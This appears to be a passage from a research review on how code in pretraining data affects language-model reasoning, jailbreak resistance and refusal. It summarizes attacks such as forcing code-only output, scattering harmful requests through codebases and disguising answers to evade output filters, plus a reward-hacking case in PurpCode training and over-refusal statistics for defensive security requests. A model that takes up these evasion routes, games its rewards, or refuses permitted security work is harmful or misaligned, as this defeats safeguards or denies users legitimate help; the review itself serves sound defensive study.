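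To see whether code helped overall, the researchers fitted a trend between the share of code in the training data and performance on each non-programming task in BigBench, a large collection of varied tests. They then shuffled the code shares to see what trends chance alone would produce. For multiple-choice tasks in the competitive setting, the real trends varied more than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002), and the tasks that gained most gained more than chance would explain (p = 0.006). The average change was not significant. In their discussion, the researchers nevertheless write that code tends to improve aggregate performance significantly, which is a stronger claim than this test supports.

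This helps explain why studies disagree about whether code is good for reasoning. If code improves some abilities and weakens others, the average score depends on which tests are included. Models trained on code will do better on a benchmark with a lot of arithmetic, but not on one about word meanings or general knowledge.

### What share of code is best?

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, recorded the size, design and training data of 92 open pretrained models released between 2019 and 2024. They then trained a program to predict each model's benchmark scores from these features. Among models with otherwise similar recorded features, a higher share of code in the training data predicted higher programming scores but lower scores on several language tests.

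They conclude that 15–25% code balances language and programming performance well. For language tasks alone, they estimate that the best share is only about 8%, though the higher range is sometimes read as applying to those tasks. They checked both figures by training models of 460 million parameters on different mixtures, and the results largely agreed. Each run was short, at 10 billion tokens, and they compared the models' losses rather than their accuracy.

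The main analysis is observational. A developer who uses a lot of code usually wants a programming model, and may make other choices that hurt the model's performance in ordinary language. The prediction program can account only for the choices included in its inputs.

The 8% figure could be consistent with the 25% that Aryabumi and colleagues found best for reasoning. They tested nothing between 0% and 25%, so their experiment could not have found an optimum at 8%.

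*The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) suggests that no single share of code is best, even within language tasks. The researchers trained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures, with 25%, 35% or 45% code. Among the larger models, those trained on more code tended to score lower on two tests of physical common sense, HellaSwag (*r* = −0.94) and PIQA (*r* = −0.77), but somewhat higher on a test of social reasoning (*r* = 0.51) and a set of yes-or-no questions (*r* = 0.35). The researchers suggest that code contains few descriptions of the physical world but may help with more abstract reasoning.

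These correlations are weak evidence. With nine mixtures, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The two results for physical common sense meet that threshold, but neither of the gains does. Fan and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.98 for common sense as a whole. If they first averaged the mixtures at each code share, that figure rests on three points, and the threshold would be 0.997. A strong correlation can also accompany a tiny change in accuracy, because it measures only how closely the scores follow a line. The study gives two values for HellaSwag in the larger models, −0.94 in the text and −0.80 in a caption.

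The design makes it hard to attribute the losses to code. As the code share rose from 25% to 45%, the share of web pages fell from 65% to 25%, and the share of reference material such as Wikipedia rose from 10% to 30%. Web pages are an obvious source of knowledge about everyday objects, so cutting their share by more than half could explain the decline. Every mixture had at least 25% code, so the experiment didn't test whether some code is better than none.

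| Study | What the share is best for | Best share | Shares compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aryabumi and colleagues | Reasoning in language | 25% | 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100% |
| Petty and colleagues | Arithmetic, with a fixed total | 40–50% | 0–90% |
| Liu and colleagues | Language tasks alone | About 8% | Those of released models |
| Liu and colleagues | Language and programming together | 15–25% | Those of released models |
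| Fan and colleagues | Physical common sense | 25%, the lowest tested | 25, 35 and 45% |

The few shares that developers have disclosed are at or below the lower end of these estimates. Code makes up 4.5% of the training data for Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3, according to Aryabumi and colleagues, and 6.89% for Olmo 3, from late 2025. These figures may not be strictly comparable, because developers can differ on whether web page markup, programming notebooks or GitHub discussions count as code.

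A percentage also doesn't show how much code a model sees. Olmo 3's modest share of code amounts to about 409 billion tokens, slightly more than the 400 billion tokens of all kinds on which Aryabumi and colleagues trained their main models. The best share may well be lower for a training set as large as Olmo 3's, because even a small share contains plenty of examples, but none of these experiments tests this.

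Outsiders may be able to roughly estimate an undisclosed training mixture. Liu and colleagues had models generate text from only a start marker and sorted thousands of the results by type. The proportion of web-like text closely matched the proportion of web pages in the training data (*r* = 0.92). The method works on pretrained models that continue text, so it is of little use for an assistant whose pretrained version the developer has not released.

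### Why might code help?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why training on code might improve reasoning. Code has an explicit structure, since brackets and indentation show which parts belong together. It contains long-range dependencies, such as a variable used hundreds of lines after it was defined. It also breaks a problem into ordered steps, as a person might when working something out on paper.

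Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested some of these ideas in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* by altering the code used to train models. They collected 120,000 coding requests with answers in ten programming languages, and made many versions of the answers. In some they removed the spacing, renamed the variables or shuffled the comments. In others they had a language model rewrite each program as pseudocode, a flowchart or a numbered list of steps in plain English. They then fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters on each version and tested them on language, mathematics and programming.

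The numbered lists generally gave the worst results, although they kept the same steps in the same order. This is evidence against the idea that code helps only because it spells out procedures. Pseudocode and flowcharts often did as well as real code or better, except on tests of writing programs. Code with misleading comments or meaningless keywords was still useful. The models seem to benefit from a compact, regular layout, whether or not the text would run or make sense to a person.

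The researchers summarize this as structure mattering more than meaning, but their grouping makes the claim hard to interpret. They count pseudocode, flowcharts and the numbered lists as damage to structure, even though pseudocode and flowcharts often did no harm. The difference between the groups therefore depends partly on how many harmful changes each contains.

The overall benefit of code for language tasks was modest here too. For each task, the researchers compared a model with no fine-tuning to versions fine-tuned on code, on prose, or on an equal mixture of the two. Either the code version or the mixed version did best on 64% of language tasks, compared with about half expected by chance for two of four options.

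These were fine-tuning experiments on models that had already seen a lot of code, so pretraining could work differently. Pretraining on artificial data provides some evidence that structure helps. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training first on sequences generated by simple rules improved particular algorithmic skills. Such sequences contain no facts or ordinary language, so the gains must come from their structure. But different rules helped with different skills, which doesn't suggest a general improvement in reasoning.

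Petty and colleagues found that models trained on code were better at assigning words to the right roles in logical expressions. They also tested whether these models did better simply because they closed brackets more reliably, but the share of code in the training data had almost no effect on how often brackets balanced.

That result also bears on the attacks with unclosed brackets that Geiping and colleagues found. If models pretrained without code learn to balance brackets about as well as models pretrained with it, removing code might not stop those attacks. The evidence is limited because the models were fine-tuned on examples full of brackets before the test.

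None of these experiments isolates the effect of long-range dependencies. For example, renaming every variable consistently removes the meaning of the names but leaves each link between a definition and its later use intact. Researchers could test this explanation by shortening or breaking those links while keeping the layout the same.

### Does code improve instruction following?

Instruction following matters for coercion because many attacks are instructions. An attacker may tell a model to avoid the usual wording of a refusal, or to answer in Base64, and a model that follows complicated instructions more faithfully might be easier to attack this way. But it might also follow its operator's rules better, which would make it harder to coerce. So even solid evidence that code improves instruction following would not show whether code makes models easier to coerce.

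The closest evidence from pretraining comes from Aryabumi and colleagues, who gave their models 200 open-ended requests unrelated to programming. Another language model, Command R+, compared the replies in pairs and chose the better one. Against the text-only model, two models trained with code each won more often than they lost, by 6.6 percentage points.

That margin is about 13 requests out of 200. If roughly 70% of the comparisons had a winner, as in a later comparison from the same study, a simple 95% interval extends about 12 points either way and easily includes zero. Adding code to the final phase of pretraining raised the win rate against an earlier version of the model from 48.2% to 52.3%, a difference of about eight requests. The results all favour code, but they come from the same small set of requests. A judge's overall preference is also a loose measure of instruction following,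 because a reply can win by being better informed or better written.

Waheed and colleagues included IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, but their main conclusions combine it with tests of common sense, science and logic, so the effect on instruction following alone is unclear. Ma and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on programming requests helped their models follow instructions, but their evidence is that the models wrote better code. Petty and colleagues did not test instruction following because they considered their models too small.

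Code may teach the narrower skill of producing output in a fixed format. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) discusses small models that call external tools by writing short structured commands. It argues that a model trained on 65% code is more likely to write such commands because their quotation marks, colons and curly brackets are common in code and rare in prose. But a model can learn the format without learning when to use a tool. This matters for coercion because a tendency to continue anything that looks structured could help an attacker without making the model any better at following legitimate instructions.

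Researchers could test this directly with fairly few resources by giving the safety-trained models that Chang and colleagues built on Dolma, with and without code, instructions that a program can check, some about prose and some about structured output. If the models trained on code did better only on structured output, that would point to a learned formatting habit rather than a general ability to follow instructions.

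## Can models keep the code and refuse reliably?

To a large extent, models can train on code and still refuse reliably, at least for requests like those in their safety training. Fine-tuning on malicious coding requests made models refuse many more of them, usually with little loss of programming ability. One method also made a model refuse fewer harmless security requests. But no one has shown that any method works reliably on formats its developers did not anticipate. Removing code from pretraining looks like the worst option, because it has the greatest drawbacks and no established benefit.

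### Less code in pretraining

Leaving code out of the Dolma corpus did not clearly change how often jailbreaks worked, and it would make a small model lose most of its ability to program and a little of its ability to reason.

If a developer halved the share of code in Olmo 3's training data instead of removing it all, about 200 billion tokens of code would remain. A model trained on that much code could presumably still read a harmful request written as a program. It could not lose that ability without becoming useless as a coding assistant.

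### Fine-tuning on malicious coding requests

*MOCHA* tests the most direct remedy, adding the missing safety examples. The researchers generated about 10,000 training examples covering different kinds of malicious software. Some were single requests, and others were conversations that split a malicious task into harmless-looking steps. The researchers fine-tuned nine models with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small number of added weights.

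They kept one kind of malware, the logic bomb, out of the training data and used it as a second test. The table shows the percentage of malicious prompts each model rejected before and after fine-tuning, and its average score on two sets of ordinary programming problems.

| Model | Rejected, known threats | Rejected, withheld threat | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0% → 88.5% | 38.0% → 71.0% | 80.1 → 79.3 |
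| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.0% → 62.5% | 26.0% → 44.5% | 76.0 → 74.2 |
| Deepseek-Coder-6.7B | 22.5% → 52.0% | 9.0% → 30.5% | 69.3 → 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0% → 55.0% | 16.0% → 47.0% | 55.6 → 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 11.0% → 36.5% | 5.5% → 23.5% | 50.0 → 46.1 |

Across all nine models, the rejection rate for the withheld threat rose by about 23 points on average, nearly as much as for the known threats, while programming scores fell by about one point. Rejection rates also rose for requests that other researchers had collected. On RMCBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's rate rose from 66.4% to 90.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 12.9% to 39.5%.

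The training carries over to new subjects, but it is far from reliable. Even the best model accepted 29% of the prompts about the withheld threat. The results are also weak evidence about new formats, because both tests came from the same process and mostly asked for malicious code in ordinary language. Fine-tuned models might still comply when the request is written as a program.

The programming scores show that the models did not start refusing ordinary coding problems. But the main results do not cover harmless requests that sound suspicious, where excessive caution would be most likely to appear.

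Adding a written safety instruction at the start of each conversation takes even less work, but it was much less effective. It raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's average rejection rate on the two tests from 49.0% to 56.3%, compared with 79.8% after fine-tuning. It lowered Llama-3.2-3B's rate from 22.8% to 18.3%.

### Teaching a model to be safe in code

In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) argue that existing safety training is based almost entirely on natural language. They also found existing safety datasets poorly suited to code. Filtering a widely used one for malicious coding requests yielded only 744, so they used a language model to expand these to 2,000.

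Researchers have studied a setting that forces a model to output only valid program text. Developers use it to prevent syntax errors, but it also prevents the model from writing a refusal in prose. The attacker changes this setting as well as the input, so this isn't quite coercion as defined earlier, but it is still a good test of whether a model's safety depends on being able to answer in prose.

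Their training method, CodeShield, teaches a model to prefer a prose refusal first, a harmless, unrelated program second, and a malicious program last. This gives a model that can't refuse in words something safe to write. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on the same malicious requests with prose refusals as the only safe answers. The table gives average attack success rates on two test sets. A language model judged which attacks succeeded, and it agreed with human raters on 87% of a sample.

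| Model | Output allowed | Before | Prose refusals only | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Anything | 28.4% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Code only | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anything | 71.9% | 34.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code only | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Anything | 54.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Code only | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

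Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on prose refusals nearly solved the problem when the model could answer freely, but hardly helped when it had to write code. Adding safe answers in code closed that gap without any change to pretraining. This is good evidence that a lack of suitable safety examples causes much of the weakness, at least when the model must answer in code.

The effect on programming ability varied by model. On two standard tests, the average share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 68.6% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, rose slightly for Qwen2.5-7B, and fell from 53.7% to 46.9% for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B's loss of nearly seven points is substantial, though Zhang and colleagues call the losses acceptable. Llama-3-8B lost even more when trained with prose refusals alone, so the safe answers in code don't seem to be the cause.

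The study did not measure how often the trained models refuse harmless requests. Such refusals could be unusually confusing in the code-only setting, because the user might get an unrelated program with no explanation.

### Reasoning about intent before answering

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) tried a more ambitious approach in *PurpCode*. They first fine-tuned a model on examples of analysing the user's intent and checking the relevant safety rules before answering. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on malicious requests, ordinary programming problems and basic security questions.

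The rewards had to balance caution and usefulness. In early versions, the model learned that writing no code always counted as secure, so the researchers gave full reward only for secure code and 0.8 for a refusal.

The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter model. SafeCoder is an earlier training method that also aims to make models write secure code.

| Test | Before | SafeCoder | PurpCode |
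|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to requests for help with cyberattacks | 99.1% | 99.5% | 96.2% |
| Safe replies to attacks by university teams | 96.1% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Secure code under attacks by university teams | 47.9% | 67.9% | 79.3% |
| Harmless but suspicious security requests answered | 90.1% | 26.3% | 97.9% |
| Programming problems solved, HumanEval+ | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.4% |
| Programming problems solved, MBPP+ | 68.5% | 59.0% | 66.4% |

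PurpCode is the clearest example of a method that keeps coding ability while refusing nearly all malicious requests and few harmless ones. Training cut the 14-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on harmless security requests from about 10% to about 2%. SafeCoder also scores well on safety, but much of its apparent safety comes from refusing too often, since it answered barely a quarter of the harmless requests.

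However, these tests don't show that PurpCode makes models refuse malicious requests more often. The original model already gave safe replies to more than 96% of them, and most of the improvement was in writing secure code for ordinary users. On the 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, the trained model did worse, with unsafe replies rising from about 9 to 38. The researchers attribute this to randomness, but the increase is too large to come from chance in the replies alone. It may still be specific to that training run, since a variant that chose its training problems differently scored 99.2%.

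The 8-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues entered in an Amazon competition had more room for improvement. The first stage of training doubled its safety score under attacks by five university teams, and reinforcement learning raised the score by a further factor of 1.2.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the reasoning, because PurpCode and SafeCoder also used different training data. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee safety. The reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested often identified a request as harmful, then generated a justification for answering it and answered. Safety probably depends more on what a model learns to reason about than on whether it reasons.

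### Adding safety data during pretraining

Developers can also add safety examples during pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested when to start. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, including code. The safety data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and harmful requests paired with refusals. Some versions also had a special tag marking harmful text.

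One version got this material from the start of training, another after 20% of training and a third after 60%. A fourth never got it and was trained only on text rated as safe. All the models then had the same post-training, which included ordinary safety examples.

With normal text generation, starting after 20% or 60% tended to give the safest models. Starting after about 20% also preserved safety best when Sam and colleagues later fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics. This could be useful for a coding assistant, which usually gets a lot of further training on code, but they did not test that.

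The timing of the safety data made no noticeable difference to jailbreak resistance under normal generation. The researchers tested this with attack strings found by GCG, the automatic search that Geiping and colleagues also used. Adding the data earlier helped only when the models used a procedure that follows ten continuations at once and discards those most likely to lead to the harmful-text tag. This procedure takes more computation, and with it the models given safety data earlier refused somewhat more harmless requests.

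The approach did not obviously reduce general ability. Average scores on seven benchmarks ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model that had safety data from the start scored highest. None of the seven benchmarks tests programming, and none of the attacks used requests written as code. A developer also can't apply the approach to an existing model without repeating much of its pretraining.

### Filters on input and output

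A filter is a separate classifier that can block a request or stop a reply. Developers can add one to a finished model without changing its training, so it doesn't make the model less useful for coding unless it blocks legitimate work. It can't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone running the model can leave the filter out.

Anthropic published the first version of its filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They blocked a variety of jailbreaks, including types they had not been trained on. They raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

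In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then found ways past that design. One kind of attack scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a harmless-looking codebase. Another got the model to disguise its answer so that a filter checking only the output did not flag it. Such attacks can also make the answers much worse. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49.0%.

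The researchers' main fix was to check each reply together with the request that produced it, since a disguised answer is easier to recognize in context. To save computing power, they later added a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity. It screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a larger filter. The probe might work even when the model fails to refuse, because Tian and colleagues found that models that had stopped refusing still carried information about whether a request was harmful.

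| Filter design | Serious breaches found | Computing cost relative to first design | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| Request and reply checked together | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a larger filter | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

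If the first design still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the last would add less than 1%.

The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the first design's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Outside the main test, experts also found jailbreaks for the third design that worked on all the target questions, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

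Cunningham and colleagues highlight the fall in refusals from the published 0.38% to 0.05%. The new design can't account for most of that fall, because their own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of real requests.

These filters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Relatively few people ask about those subjects, so a low refusal rate across all traffic could hide frequent false alarms for specialists. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifier did. Malicious code is probably harder to filter, since security professionals routinely discuss the same techniques as attackers.

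Experience with Claude Fable 5 suggests that it is hard to block misuse without also blocking harmless coding work. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. But security researchers complained that the model's safeguards often blocked harmless work such as analysing code, according to the French news report *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*.

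Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. Some dual-use work, such as virology, remained blocked. A developer can loosen a filter much faster than it can retrain a model, but a cut that large suggests that a filter can be badly miscalibrated at first.

### The cost to people defending systems

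*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on refusals of legitimate security work. Its 2,390 requests come from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of them, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. These are 2024 models, and the figures count vague or evasive answers as refusals, so current rates of outright refusal could be quite different.

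The models refused most often where defenders arguably needed help most. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of requests without them.

Models refused users more often when they said they were authorized (21.8%, compared with 11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that models treat such statements as a sign of a jailbreak. That is plausible, since attackers often make the same claim, but another explanation may be that people mention their authorization mainly when asking for something sensitive.

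When the researchers removed the statements from refused requests and tried again, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. But if they retried only those requests, the rate could hardly have risen. Judging by the other percentages, their most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both suspicious words and a claim of authorization, seems to come from only about ten requests.

These results show a difficulty with training models to judge intent. A model usually can't check who the user is, and an attacker can claim any purpose. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging the technical content of the request instead of the user's intent. A developer would weigh how much an answer would help an attacker against how much it would help defenders, and consider how often legitimate users ask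 for it.

OpenAI's safe-completion training also focuses on the answer rather than the request. The model learns to be as helpful as possible without including dangerous detail, so it can explain a sensitive subject in general terms instead of refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports better safety on dual-use requests and about the same safety on openly malicious ones. The method seems to suit security questions better than code, because a program often can't be made vaguer and still work.

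### Does protection carry over to new formats?

Refusal training carries over only partly to new kinds of attack, and usually less well than to new subjects. The 32-billion-parameter version of *PurpCode* resisted 93.9% to 99.6% of single-message jailbreaks, depending on the kind, including one that draws words in ASCII art. Against an attack spread over several messages, it resisted 87.8% of attempts, compared with 95.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest this is because their reinforcement learning used only single messages.

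Refusal can also fail when a model relies on one kind of safe answer. When Zhang and colleagues forced GPT-5 to answer in code, it often wrote an empty placeholder instead of a malicious program. Once they ruled out that placeholder, the attack's success rate on one test set rose from 55% to 70%. CodeShield is designed to avoid this problem by using many different harmless programs as safe answers.

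That variety seems to help. When an attacker could revise the restrictions on CodeShield's output up to ten times, the success rate stayed below 13% on all three models. This probably understates the risk, because the rate includes only the final attempt, while a real attacker would keep any earlier success. Even by this count, the rate rose from 3.3% to 8.6% in one case.

None of these training studies tested requests written as unfinished programs, engineering specifications or ciphers, so it is unknown whether their methods would help against the attacks that exposed the problem. There is reason for caution, because Liang and colleagues found that some models that resisted the published CodeAttack format failed against a newer code-based attack.

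For now, a developer's best choice is probably to keep code in the training data, add varied safety examples in both prose and code, and include plenty of harmless security requests. A filter is worth adding for the most dangerous subjects, where false alarms affect fewer people.

Researchers could measure how well safety training carries over to new formats by leaving out one format at a time. They would train a model on safety examples in, say, prose, Python and specifications, and then test it on requests in Base64 or C++. They would also need to test harmless requests in the withheld format, to detect models that refuse everything unfamiliar.
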